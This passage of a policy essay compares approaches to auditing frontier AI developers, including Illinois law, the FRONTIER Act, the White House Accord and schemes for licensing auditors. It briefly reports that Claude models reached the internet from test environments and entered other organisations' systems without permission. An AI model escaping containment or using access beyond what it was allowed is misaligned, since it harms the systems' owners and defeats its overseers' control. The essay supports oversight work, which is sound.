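Vietnam also sorts AI systems by risk, but appears to require more independent checking than the EU. According to Cooley, high-risk systems there must undergo conformity assessments, audits and independent testing before deployment and again after significant changes. Medium-risk and low-risk systems have lighter duties, such as transparency and incident reporting. This fits the proportionality argument more closely, because high-risk systems receive independent scrutiny. Cooley's brief summary does not specify which uses count as high-risk or who may do the testing. If the high-risk class is broad, Vietnam will need many more assessors per system than the EU.

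California Governor Gavin Newsom used a similar argument in 2024 when he vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required the developers of very large and expensive models to hire an independent auditor every year. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), he objected that the bill imposed strict standards based on a model's size without adequately considering whether it was deployed in a high-risk setting.

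Newsom had a point about ordinary harms. A customer-service chatbot may run on an enormous model and cause no harm greater than a wrong delivery date. A rule based on size could burden that model's maker, and it would not cover simple software such as COMPAS.

But SB 1047 was mainly about catastrophes, such as someone using a model to help build a biological weapon. For this kind of harm, a model's abilities matter more than its intended use. A model sold for customer service might still give dangerous help to a skilled attacker who got around its safeguards.

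California has since followed Newsom's reasoning only in part. The 2026 companion chatbot law requires audits for a particular use, but the frontier law Newsom signed in 2025 still applies to companies largely based on the size of their models.

### Models with no single use

General-purpose models are hard to fit into a list of high-risk uses. The language model behind the hiring tool can also write software, summarise medical notes or tutor a child, and its developer can't predict every product that customers will build on it. The law would class nearly every such model as high-risk if it went by the most dangerous possible use, and almost none if it went by the most common use.

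The EU classifies the finished system. If a developer releases a model without a specific purpose and a vendor turns it into a hiring product, the vendor becomes the provider of a high-risk system. Likewise, a company that gives a high-risk purpose to an existing general-purpose system, such as a chatbot, becomes the provider and takes on all the duties that follow.

This solves much of the problem in principle, as long as the company that chooses the purpose can learn enough about the underlying technology. The Omnibus strengthened this part of the Act. The original provider of a repurposed system must share documentation, disclose known limitations and ways the system fails, and give technical access for testing. But it can avoid these duties by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one, so a cautious developer has an obvious reason to put that restriction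 in its terms of use.

Informal use is harder to regulate. Suppose the hospital group cancels its contract with the vendor, and a recruiter starts pasting applications into an ordinary chatbot and asking for a score out of 100. The hospital group has probably become the provider of a high-risk system, and should have prepared documentation and carried out a conformity assessment, but it may not realise this. Regulators would struggle to find out, because there is no new product to register or inspect, and the nurse would have no more reason to suspect anything than before.

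AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps with little supervision, make the boundary even harder to enforce. Freshfields reports that the draft guidelines apply the rules on combined systems to agents that coordinate with one another, so a provider could not treat each agent separately. But an office assistant that sorts email may later rank job candidates, even if neither its provider nor its users specified that purpose.

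Some dangers, such as the theft of a model, also arise before there is any use to classify. The AI Act covers general-purpose models in a separate chapter partly for this reason, and it places extra duties on the most capable ones. Those duties depend on the model's capabilities and reach, regardless of what customers build with it.

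## Limiting the duty to the largest developers

The EU's extra duties for the most capable models include some outside checking, but it is mostly voluntary. Brundage and colleagues note that companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models agree to independent evaluations if they can find qualified assessors. Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed by January 2026. Illinois has made an outside audit compulsory for the largest developers, and a bill in the US Congress would do the same nationally.

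### Why start with a few companies

A regulator can easily find the largest developers. Most companies can't buy enough computing power to train one of the most capable models, and revenue appears in company accounts. A regulator looking for every hiring tool would have to search thousands of vendors, many of them tiny.

The largest developers can also afford an audit. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with what they call very high uncertainty, that a basic audit of a frontier developer would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and a more thorough one $1 million or more. A $1 million audit would cost a company with $500 million in annual revenue 0.2% of that revenue. A vendor with $2 million in revenue could not afford these prices, though an audit of its simpler product should cost less.

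The main argument for limiting the duty to the largest developers is that auditing and repairing one of their models can improve thousands of products. The developer chooses what data to train the model on and which requests it should refuse. Every company that builds on the model inherits these choices and can do little to change them.

This argument supports a broader audit than either Illinois or the federal bill requires. If the model rates the same career history differently under different names, the hiring tool may inherit the bias. But both texts are about catastrophes, so an auditor could follow either one without checking for such bias.

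Some risks also arise before anyone has bought a product. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that Anthropic has disclosed four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI have also disclosed testing incidents. Theft is another risk at this stage, and Brundage and colleagues report that at least two frontier companies have had AI research secrets stolen.

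These incidents are better evidence that the danger exists than that auditing would reduce it. The companies disclosed the testing incidents themselves, and it is unclear whether an auditor would have prevented any of them. But an auditor with access to internal records could check whether the companies had disclosed everything.

Competition is another reason to make audits compulsory for every frontier developer. Brundage and colleagues argue that if only cautious companies pay for audits, less careful rivals can make similar safety claims at lower cost.

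### What Illinois requires

According to Cooley's summary, the Illinois law requires audits only of large frontier developers, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify. A "frontier model" is one that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, and its developer counts as "large" if its annual gross revenue exceeds $500 million.

A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it manages the models it uses internally. Every year, an independent auditor must assess the company's internal controls and whether it has substantially complied with the law. The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted report. It must also give the report to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. Every three months, the company must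 normally send the agency a summary of its own assessments of the risks from internal use.

Because the developer writes the framework, the auditor mostly checks whether the developer kept its own promises. If one developer promises to withhold any model that could give a novice substantial help with a biological weapon, and another promises only to consider withholding it, the second will find its audit easier to pass. Cooley warns that audit findings may become evidence in investigations and lawsuits, which gives developers another reason to promise little.

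### The FRONTIER Act's three tiers

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is a federal bill sponsored by Representative Jay Obernolte. The text dated 22 July 2026 is a draft for introduction, with blanks for the bill number and the committee, so its terms could change before any vote. It would sort developers into three tiers:

- **Frontier developers** have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations. They would publish a report on each new model and notify the government of critical safety incidents, but would not need an audit.
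- **Large frontier developers** have also had revenue of more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous 36 months. They would publish a risk framework and hire an independent auditor every year to check that they follow it.
- **Very large frontier developers** have had revenue of more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over the same period. They would need the yearly audit and also continuing assessment by an independent verification organisation (IVO) licensed by the Commerce Department, with a report at least every six months.

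The totals include affiliates, which makes it harder for a company to avoid a tier by moving its research into a subsidiary. A company that broke the audit rules could face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, with each day counted as a separate violation.

Like the one in Illinois, the yearly audit tests whether a company keeps its own promises. An IVO would have to judge whether those promises are good enough, which the FRONTIER Act defines as enough protection for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. This is much harder than checking records to see whether a company ran a promised test. To weigh a possible cancer drug against a small chance of a deadly pandemic, an IVO would have to estimate both, and two honest assessors could reach very different answers.

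The IVO would send each report to the company and the government at the same time. The company would have 14 days to explain how it would fix any problems, and the IVO would then have seven days to give its opinion of the plan. If new information showed that an earlier favourable finding no longer held, the IVO would have to report this within seven days. It would have 72 hours to notify the Secretary of Commerce of an imminent catastrophic risk, and the Secretary could then suspend work on the model or use of it. These rules would also apply to models that the company used only internally.

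The strictest duty, which would require very large developers to hire an IVO, might start late. They would have at least a year to do so after the government licensed the first IVO with room for a client. The duty would never begin if no suitable organisation applied for a licence.

The bill would also bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in several areas, including outside audits of catastrophic risk. This would probably override Illinois's audit requirement, though lawyers could dispute whether an already enacted duty counts as new.

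### Three imaginary developers under both texts

Halden sells a popular chatbot. Pike is a well-funded start-up with few customers. Tern is an established software company that has trained one large model cheaply. In the table, both audit duties are in force.

| | Halden | Pike | Tern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations used in largest training run | 5 × 10²⁶ | 2 × 10²⁶ | 1.5 × 10²⁶ |
| Revenue last year | $6 billion | $60 million | $700 million |
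| Revenue over 36 months | $10 billion | $80 million | $1.8 billion |
| AI spending over 36 months | $25 billion | $3 billion | $800 million |
| Illinois law | Yearly audit | No audit | Yearly audit |
| FRONTIER Act | Yearly audit and continuing IVO assessment | Yearly audit | No audit |

The two texts give the same result only for Halden. Illinois leaves out Pike because its sales are small, although low sales do not make a dangerous model safer. The federal bill leaves out Tern because it spent less than $1 billion. If Congress passed the bill and it displaced the Illinois duty, Tern would go from one compulsory audit a year to none.

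Both texts would also leave out Pike if it had not yet sold anything, no matter how much it had spent. This fits poorly with the argument about risks before release. A company could build a very capable model, use it only for its own research and have no duty to hire an auditor. Under the FRONTIER Act, it would still have to report a critical safety incident, such as the theft of its model, within 72 hours of learning of it.

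### Auditing the whole company

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed that auditors examine a developer's models and products, its computing hardware, and how it makes decisions, as well as its compliance with its own framework. The hardware matters partly because a developer that can't account for its computing power may have trained a model the auditor doesn't know about.

A narrower audit can be accurate but misleading. Halden might have a well-protected public chatbot and also a version with fewer safeguards that it built for one customer. Or it might switch on a new tool after the audit, so that the tested chatbot no longer matches the one people use.

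An auditor could find these problems only with information that Halden does not publish, such as internal risk assessments, incident reports, records of computing use and versions of the model without safeguards. Halden might reasonably worry about leaks. To reduce that risk, Brundage and colleagues suggest having auditors work on company premises or on monitored devices, as advisers sometimes do before a merger.

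Their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) describe how much work an auditor has done and how much deception the audit could detect. The dates and costs below are their rough estimates from January 2026.

| Level | Time and access | What it could find | What it could miss | When feasible | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; tests of several model versions and some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in safeguards | Practices that differ from the documents; deliberate concealment | Already feasible | $300,000–$600,000 |
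| AAL-2, moderate | Months; deeper technical access, internal safety records and staff interviews | Negligence; selective reporting of test results | Hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to models and authority to examine anything | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion between several parties | Perhaps early 2027, with prompt investment | Several million dollars a year |
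| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; checks on hardware and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Perhaps late 2027, with prompt investment | Several million dollars a year |

Suppose Halden ran eight safety tests and published only the six favourable results. An AAL-1 audit team would probably accept the published account without checking it. At AAL-2, the team could compare the account with internal records and notice the missing tests. If Halden had hidden an entire model, the auditor would probably need AAL-3 to discover it.

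Brundage and colleagues recommend that every frontier developer undergo at least an AAL-1 audit, and that the most advanced companies reach AAL-2 soon. Neither the FRONTIER Act nor Cooley's summary of the Illinois law specifies an assurance level. The FRONTIER Act would give auditors access to all information "reasonably necessary" for their work, which permits a thorough investigation but does not guarantee one. Two companies could therefore meet the same duty with audits of very different depth.

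### What the companies have agreed to

Some developers have accepted more scrutiny than the law requires. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, had begun receiving "employee-like access". METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic also uses SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators. It wants evaluators who understand how tests of frontier models can go wrong, hold no equity in the company they evaluate, and do not depend on it financially or operationally.

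This access sounds closer to AAL-2 than to the short tests usual in the industry. But Anthropic chose its evaluators, and no law requires it to keep them. The arrangement shows that a developer can open its records to outsiders when it wants to. It is weaker evidence of how a reluctant company would treat an auditor it was forced to hire.

Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the drafters of a bipartisan federal proposal are converging on independent verification. Fathom, a non-profit that promotes IVOs, acknowledges that the harder question is what verification should look like. In its own model, companies volunteer and receive a mark of trust and more legal certainty in return, whereas the FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to take part. A company can therefore support independent verification but oppose making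 it mandatory.

Six companies made a joint promise on 29 September 2026, when Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. According to Mascellino, it calls for four layers of protection for frontier models:

- internal controls that monitor what models can do and how they behave;
- an internal team to check that those controls work;
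- an independent external "auditor or evaluator" to assess them as well;
- an independent committee of the board to receive the reports and make sure that the company fixes any problems.

The Accord created no legal duties, though President Trump called it morally binding.

The companies and the administration added dates on 3 December. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that each company agreed to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by 31 December 2026. SpaceX now takes part in place of xAI. But Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The companies also have until 31 January 2027 to put minimum standards for their controls in place, so an auditor could start a month before those standards exist and have little to audit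 against.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the Accord does not specify who is qualified to do the assessments, what counts as independence, or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells AI assurance and would probably gain from stricter requirements, but the criticism is sound. Halden could hire the consultants who designed its controls, ask them to look at a single product, and still claim to have kept its promise. The phrase "auditor or evaluator" is another gap, because an evaluator might run some tests without judging whether the company met any standard.

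The signatories may fill some of these gaps themselves. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the companies will meet regularly to set safety standards and best practices, and that AIUC, a start-up, has already published a framework for AI safety audits. This would give auditors standards to apply, but the companies under audit would be writing their own criteria. The Accord also binds only its signatories, so a seventh company with an equally capable model has made no commitment under it.

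### Where the thresholds fall short

A threshold based on computing power becomes less useful as training requires less of it. Suppose better methods halve the computing power needed for a given ability every year. If a model took 4 × 10²⁶ operations to train in 2026, an equally capable one would take 2 × 10²⁶ in 2027 and 1 × 10²⁶ in 2028. The Illinois duty starts in 2028 but covers only models that took more than 10²⁶ operations, so a new company could then match the 2026 model without needing an audit.

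Supporters can reply that Halden would have reached that ability two years earlier, while being audited. Brundage and colleagues argue that lessons from the most advanced models can improve the testing and safeguards of those that catch up later. This is a good reason to audit the largest developers first. But knowing that a kind of model is dangerous does not show whether the new company has protected its own model from theft.

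A model's capability also depends on more than training, since developers can often get better results by letting it use more computing power while it works on an answer. The FRONTIER Act counts computing power used for later rounds of training, which many simpler definitions might miss, but not computing power used to answer questions. It also covers only general-purpose models, so a small model trained on biological data could be dangerous and still fall outside every tier.

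Open-weight models cause a different problem because their developers publish the weights, or numerical parameters, so anyone can download a model, run it privately and remove its safeguards. A yearly audit might find a serious fault months after release, when the developer can no longer recall the copies, so a useful check has to come before release. The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this by listing the release of a model's weights among the changes that may require a new risk assessment and public report. But a developer that gives its model away may have too little revenue for the audit requirement to apply.

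Brundage and colleagues leave open-weight models out of their main proposal because only some of the proposal applies to such models. The researchers also know of no Chinese model that outsiders tested before its release. An American audit duty might be hard to enforce against a foreign developer whose model is already free to download.

The FRONTIER Act does not make clear whose computing power counts when a company modifies another developer's model. Under the Act, the total includes the original training and any later changes "the developer applies". The hiring tool's vendor might download a model that took 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train and adjust it with another 10²², or 0.005% as many. The Act could then make the vendor a frontier developer, or it could count only the vendor's own contribution.

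The revenue and spending thresholds would exempt a small company that modifies another developer's model, whatever the modification. This is sensible if the company has only trained the model to read job applications, but less so if it has removed the safeguards from a powerful model and is selling the result. Even if an auditor had approved the original developer's safeguards, that approval would not apply to the modified version.

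Small deployers can also do harm with a model that nobody has modified. The hospital group's cutoff of 70 might screen out older applicants even if the AI developer passed every audit. The usual reply is that frontier audits should be one layer among several. The FRONTIER Act would leave states free to regulate how businesses use AI, including through civil rights and consumer protection laws, so a state could still require an audit of the hospital group. It is unclear whether any state will, since California dropped even its audit duty for developers of such tools.

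Lawmakers could update the thresholds as the technology changes. The FRONTIER Act would require the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to review them at least every two years, with the power to raise them but not lower them. There is a case for allowing increases, because as the industry grows and prices rise, a fixed threshold will cover more companies, including some that pose no catastrophic risk.

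If training a dangerous model comes to require less computation, the computing threshold may need to be lowered. Should 5 × 10²⁵ operations become enough, the Under Secretary could say so publicly but would need Congress to change the law. Giving the Under Secretary power only to raise thresholds makes most sense if they start low. The revenue threshold for large developers does start low, at an average of about $17 million a year, but the computing threshold may not be low enough.

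Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI by performance instead, as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad range of tests. This would include a capable model that was cheap to train. But companies would find it harder to predict whether the duty applied to them, because that would depend on their rivals' results and on which tests the regulator chose. Brundage and colleagues accept that computing power and revenue are easier to administer, but want any threshold in law to be adjustable. They also mention letting expert regulators grant quick exemptions. Congress could then set a lower threshold without forcing every company above it to pay for an audit, provided the government could hire enough people who understand the models.

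## Licensing auditors before requiring audits

Illinois will require audits from 2028 and let developers choose their auditors. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, auditors there must follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but few such standards exist for AI yet. Some lawmakers, researchers and audit firms want governments to decide who is competent to audit AI, and to build up a supply of such people, before requiring audits.

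California has mostly taken this route. On 9 September 2026, Governor Newsom signed one law that sets up a register of AI auditors and another that lets the state designate auditors with proven expertise. Neither law requires any company to have an audit.

### The case for building the profession first

In most places, anyone can claim to be an AI auditor. If a law suddenly required hundreds of companies to be audited, they would have to hire whoever was available, and their customers would struggle to tell careful auditors from careless ones. Careful auditors would suffer too, because, as Partnership on AI's *Building Justified Trust in AI Assurers* points out, even a rigorous evaluation may fall short if people have no reason to trust the evaluator's competence and impartiality.

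Starting slowly also gives regulators time to learn what a good audit involves. The committee's analysis quotes Anthropic making this argument in 2024. Anthropic expected some form of outside testing to become a legal requirement, but thought it was not yet obvious which standards would work and suggested trying a prototype to find out.

By June 2026, Anthropic no longer wanted to wait. It proposed that developers of advanced systems be required to hire a qualified independent evaluator within six months of a new law. In those six months, the government would write standards for evaluators, explore licensing them and help fund new ones. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that risks which once seemed abstract were now "clearly here". Waiting does have a drawback, because California's register doesn't open until 2029 and developers will release many more models before then.

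The California Chamber of Commerce and three technology trade groups have also called for a proper auditing profession, in a letter opposing AB 1405, the bill to register auditors. They want auditors to face legal consequences for misconduct, protect trade secrets and follow standards clear enough for courts to rely on. They may have considered the bill inadequate, but a company that dislikes audits can also keep objecting that the profession isn't ready.

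In practice, few people will train for an auditing licence if no company has to buy an audit. Governments can reward companies that volunteer for audits, for instance by letting them use a good audit as evidence in court. They can also pass an audit requirement now but delay its start until there are licensed auditors, as the FRONTIER Act would do for the very largest developers.

### An invented audit firm

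Larkfield is an imaginary firm that wants to audit Halden, the large chatbot developer from the earlier example. Nine of Larkfield's 12 staff are engineers with years of experience testing language models, and the other three used to audit companies' information security. Nearly all of Larkfield's income comes from AI developers. Last year it helped Halden design controls that detect dangerous requests, and one of its engineers, Mara, ran safety testing at Halden until seven months ago.

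### Accreditation under international standards

The most developed way of deciding who may audit is a chain of standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC).

| Organisation | What it does | Standard it must meet |
|---|---|---|
| Accreditation body | Checks that certification bodies are competent and impartial | ISO/IEC 17011 |
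| Certification body | Audits organisations and issues certificates | ISO/IEC 17021-1, plus ISO/IEC 42006:2025 for AI |
| Audited organisation | Runs an AI management system | ISO/IEC 42001 |

An AI management system is the set of policies, responsibilities and procedures an organisation uses to control its work with AI. The hiring tool's vendor, for example, would need a process for assessing risks and someone responsible for acting on the results.

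ISO/IEC 17021-1 covers certifiers of every kind of management system, from quality to information security. In July 2025, ISO/IEC (2025) added requirements for those who certify AI management systems. Each auditor needs:

- education or professional training equivalent to a university level;
- at least four years of full-time work in information technology or data protection, and at least one year related to AI;
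- at least 24 hours of training that covers audits of AI management systems;
- at least ten days of auditing, or three management-system audits, within the past five years, partly under a more experienced auditor's supervision.

Larkfield's engineers know the technology but have never audited a management system. They could advise an audit team as technical experts, but would have to train on other people's audits before acting as auditors. The three security auditors would have too little AI experience if they have worked with AI for less than a year. Larkfield also needs qualified people outside the audit team to review its reports, which is hard for a firm of 12.

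An audit team leader normally needs experience of three AI management-system audits. Few people had this when the standard was published, so three information-security audits can count instead for up to two years after the year of publication, apparently until the end of 2027. This is a sensible way to start, but some early team leaders may have little experience of auditing AI.

Larkfield's work for Halden is another obstacle. A certifier may not advise its certification clients on management systems for AI, information security, data protection or risk management, or carry out their internal audits, even under another name. Larkfield would have to stop advising Halden, and its recent design work would probably rule it out as Halden's certifier for some time afterwards. It would also need insurance, or an equivalent, in proportion to its clients' revenue, which could be expensive with a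 client like Halden, whose revenue is $6 billion a year.

If Larkfield gained accreditation and then failed to meet the requirements, the accreditation body could suspend or withdraw its accreditation. ISO/IEC 17011 requires the accreditation body to have an appeals process. But Larkfield could still sell unaccredited audits unless a law or a customer required accreditation.

A certificate from this chain covers a company's management system and does not establish that any model is safe. ISO/IEC requires the certificate to state that it does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services. The vendor could hold one for having a sound bias-testing procedure and keeping good records, even if its tool still ignores everything after the second page of an application.

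*New standard for firms certifying AI management systems* (2025), from the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW), warns against treating ISO/IEC 42006 as a standard for every kind of AI audit. A separate ISO/IEC standard governs product certification, though a product certifier can use the management-system certificate to avoid repeating some checks. Management-system certification is therefore useful for checking how a company is run, but a regulator worried about a dangerous model would also need auditors who can test the model.

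### California's register of auditors

The final text of AB 1405, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), requires California's Government Operations Agency to open a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering.

A covered audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law on AI. The child safety audits that California now requires for companion chatbots would probably count. A voluntary test of whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon probably would not, unless a state law required the controls being tested. Larkfield could therefore do much of its current work without registering.

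Joining the register looks easy. An auditor must supply:

- its business details and a description of its services in no more than 500 words;
- the California laws it audits against;
- any certifications or accreditations it holds;
- its operating procedure, including the standards it applies and the basis for any claims about the accuracy of its methods.

AB 1405 does not require auditors to pass an exam or have a minimum amount of experience. An audit team must collectively have the necessary skills, but at first the auditing firm decides whether its team does. The public will at least be able to compare auditors' stated methods and credentials, and the agency can add professional standards later.

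Larkfield could register, but it could not audit the controls it designed for Halden, because an auditor may not evaluate its own work. It could audit other parts of Halden only if their relationship would not reasonably be expected to affect Larkfield's judgement. Mara would have to wait another five months before auditing Halden's safety testing, because the law requires a 12-month gap after such a job.

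The restriction on auditors moving to a company they audit is weaker. An earlier draft would have barred them from taking a job there for 12 months after the audit. The final text bars them from seeking or accepting one only while they are taking part in the audit, so a Larkfield engineer could apply for a job at Halden right after finishing its audit.

Every report must state the audit's limits, including anything within its scope that the auditor could not assess and any important gaps in access. This should make it harder for Halden to present a narrow audit as a general endorsement. But Halden is the only party the auditor must give the report to, and CalMatters' text does not require either of them to publish it.

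Anyone can report an auditor's misconduct to the agency, which may investigate, remove the auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general. Before removing an auditor, the agency must give it written notice and a reasonable chance to fix the problem or contest the removal. This system depends heavily on complaints, but Halden has no reason to complain that Larkfield was too lenient, and the public may never see the evidence. Larkfield's own employees are the most likely to come forward, and AB 1405 protects them from retaliation if they report a violation.

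Under AB 1405, licensed accountants count as meeting the rules on independence and competence if they follow their own profession's standards. The agency refers violations to the California Board of Accountancy, which investigates. This spares accountants from following two sets of rules. But accountants do not have to show that they understand machine learning to get a licence, and the state will rely on the profession's general rule that they take only work they are competent to do.

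### State designation under SB 813

AB 1405 covers anyone who sells covered audits, whereas SB 813 lets the state recognise auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risk as "independent verification organisations". SB 813 takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney.

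The final text of SB 813 gives the Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write the application requirements, the criteria for designation and the procedures for suspending or ending a designation. The agency must consider whether an applicant can assess AI risks, has enough technical experts, manages conflicts of interest and is free from control by the companies it assesses. It must also consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The law sets no deadline for designating the first organisation.

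Larkfield would submit its staff's qualifications and the tests and methods it planned to use. Its engineers should help its application more than they would under the ISO standards. Halden could pay it a market rate, as long as the fee did not depend on the result. Once designated, Larkfield would report each year on its methods and on any relevant changes to its governance or funding.

The agency could suspend or end the designation for reasons such as a misleading report, a serious conflict of interest or poor cybersecurity. SB 813 does not specify how Larkfield could appeal, so the agency will have to settle this in its procedures. A court might also review the agency's decision under general administrative law.

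SB 813 does not require anyone to have an audit or to hire one of these organisations. A company also cannot be held liable solely because it failed to meet a standard identified under the law. If somebody sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed such a standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action." Suppose a user sues Halden after following its chatbot's dangerous medical advice. Halden could present Larkfield's favourable audit as evidence of care, but the user could still win by showing that Halden had ignored the problem. Halden therefore has some reason to volunteer for an audit, though perhaps not enough to outweigh the cost and the risk of an unfavourable report.

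The law is more modest than the draft the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection considered in July 2026. That draft would have created a state commission to write minimum standards for complying with state law and advanced standards for companies that wanted to exceed them. The Chamber of Commerce objected that seven commissioners could not have enough expertise to cover medicine, finance, transport and every other use of AI. The final version has no commission and instead requires the agency to consider existing standards and consult the working groups, which is more manageable but gives auditors less guidance.

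### A federal licence

The FRONTIER Act is before Congress as H.R. 9925, with five original cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill would license the organisations that continuously assess very large developers, but not the auditors who check large ones yearly. A yearly auditor would need relevant experience and no financial ties to its client. Larkfield could therefore audit Pike, the start-up with large spending and few sales, without a licence, but would need one to assess Halden continuously.

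The U.S. House of Representatives text requires the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to write the licensing rules within 180 days of the bill becoming law. Larkfield would submit a plan that covered:

- the tests, measurements and methods it would use;
- how it would recommend corrections and check that the developer made them;
- how it would keep its methods up to date as models changed;
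- the qualifications of its staff and any subcontractors.

The Under Secretary could grant the licence only after finding that every element of this plan was adequate and that Larkfield was independent of the AI industry. This independence test is much stricter than the one in California's laws, which focus on an auditor's independence from the company it is auditing. Even if Larkfield dropped Halden as a client, it might fail the test because AI developers provide nearly all its income. It could still work as a specialist subcontractor for a licensed organisation, but the same conflict-of-interest rules would apply to its part of the work.

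The bill also lists findings that would require the Under Secretary to revoke a licence:

- the organisation's plan is materially misleading or inaccurate;
- it departs from the plan in a way that seriously impairs its work;
- it loses its independence from the industry;
- a model it verified lacks acceptable protection against catastrophic risk;
- new technology has made its methods obsolete;
- it breaks its other duties under the bill.

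The fourth ground has an exception. Larkfield could keep its licence if it had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate correction that Halden then ignored. This rewards an assessor for reporting bad news, but it might also encourage Larkfield to protect itself by listing every conceivable weakness, which would make the serious ones harder to find.

Losing the licence matters more because the bill would largely protect assessors from lawsuits. If Larkfield carelessly approved a model that then contributed to a catastrophe, the victims could not sue it for negligence. They could sue only over death or serious physical injury caused by wilful misconduct, and would need clear and convincing evidence. Without some protection, a small firm might refuse to assess a product that could cause billions of dollars in damage. But this protection would leave the government to catch careless work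 itself. One good way to do so under the bill is for the Under Secretary to order another assessment to check an earlier finding.

Expert panels would advise on granting and revoking licences. The licensing provisions do not include an appeal process, but the rules could add one. Federal administrative law also normally requires an agency to give notice and a chance to correct the problem before revoking a licence, and it allows a challenge in court.

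### A board that inspects auditors

Brundage and colleagues would add an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Congress created the PCAOB in 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. A firm must register with it before auditing an American public company. The PCAOB sets auditing standards, punishes violations and inspects firms' work, every year for firms with more than 100 public-company clients and at least once every three years for other active firms.

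Inspection is the main difference from California's register. Under a similar AI board, Larkfield would have to show inspectors its working papers from Halden's audit, even if there had been no complaint or disaster. If Larkfield had reported that Halden's safeguards blocked 99% of dangerous requests, the inspectors could check how many requests it tried, who chose them, and whether it tested the version the public used.

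The PCAOB can fine a firm, revoke its registration or bar individuals from auditing. A firm can ask the Securities and Exchange Commission to review the penalty, then appeal to a federal court. A board overseeing AI auditors would need a similar body to review its penalties.

Partnership on AI recommends many of the same powers for bodies that oversee AI auditors, including regular tests of competence, public registers, complaint systems and published disciplinary outcomes. It also suggests compulsory professional insurance, once insurers offer suitable policies.

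An AI board would start in a weaker position than the PCAOB, because financial auditors already had detailed accounting rules and thousands of practitioners. Inspectors can easily check whether Larkfield kept its records, but they cannot judge whether 500 test questions were enough without a standard. *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* argues for a permanent board partly because any fixed standard would soon fall behind the technology. The government would also have to compete with AI companies to hire inspectors who understand frontier models.

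### How the five approaches compare

| Approach | Competence | Independence | Discipline | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO accreditation | Minimum training and experience for each auditor | No related consulting for certification clients | Suspension or loss of accreditation | Accreditation body must have an appeals process |
| AB 1405 register | Team must have the right skills, but no exam or minimum experience | No auditing of one's own work; 12-month gap after a relevant job with the client | Removal from the register; referral to the attorney general | Written notice and a chance to fix or contest the problem |
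| SB 813 designation | Expertise in AI risk; detailed criteria due by January 2028 | Freedom from the client's control; fees cannot depend on results | Suspension or loss of designation | Not specified in the law |
| FRONTIER Act licence | Government approves the staff and methods | Independence from the whole AI industry | Compulsory revocation on listed grounds | Not specified in the licensing provisions |
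| PCAOB-style board | Official standards and regular inspections | Official rules that inspectors check | Fines, bans and loss of registration | Review by a higher agency, then a court |

Larkfield would qualify for California's register soonest, but registration would show the least about its ability. ISO accreditation would test the firm's audit experience more thoroughly than its skill with models. The federal licence has the most relevant criterion, whether the firm's methods can detect catastrophic risk, but the Under Secretary would need considerable expertise to judge that.

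A government could combine these approaches. It could start with a public register, accept accreditation as evidence of good audit practice, and require a separate licence for work on the most dangerous models. It could add inspections once enough audits were finished. AB 1405 already calls for auditors to list their accreditations, so California could later make some of them compulsory through regulations or a new law.

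### Regulatory markets

Some proposals would give private organisations a larger role than checking compliance with government rules. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield set out one version in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019). The government would decide what results it wanted and license private regulators to achieve them. Companies would have to hire a licensed regulator, but could choose which one.

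Suppose the government wanted self-driving cars to have no more than one serious crash per 10 million kilometres. One private regulator might test the cars in simulations, while another monitored them on the road. They would compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the government would withdraw the licence of any regulator whose clients' cars crashed too often. Clark and Hadfield argue mainly that governments lack the expertise and speed to write detailed rules for AI, while private regulators could attract investment and technical staff.

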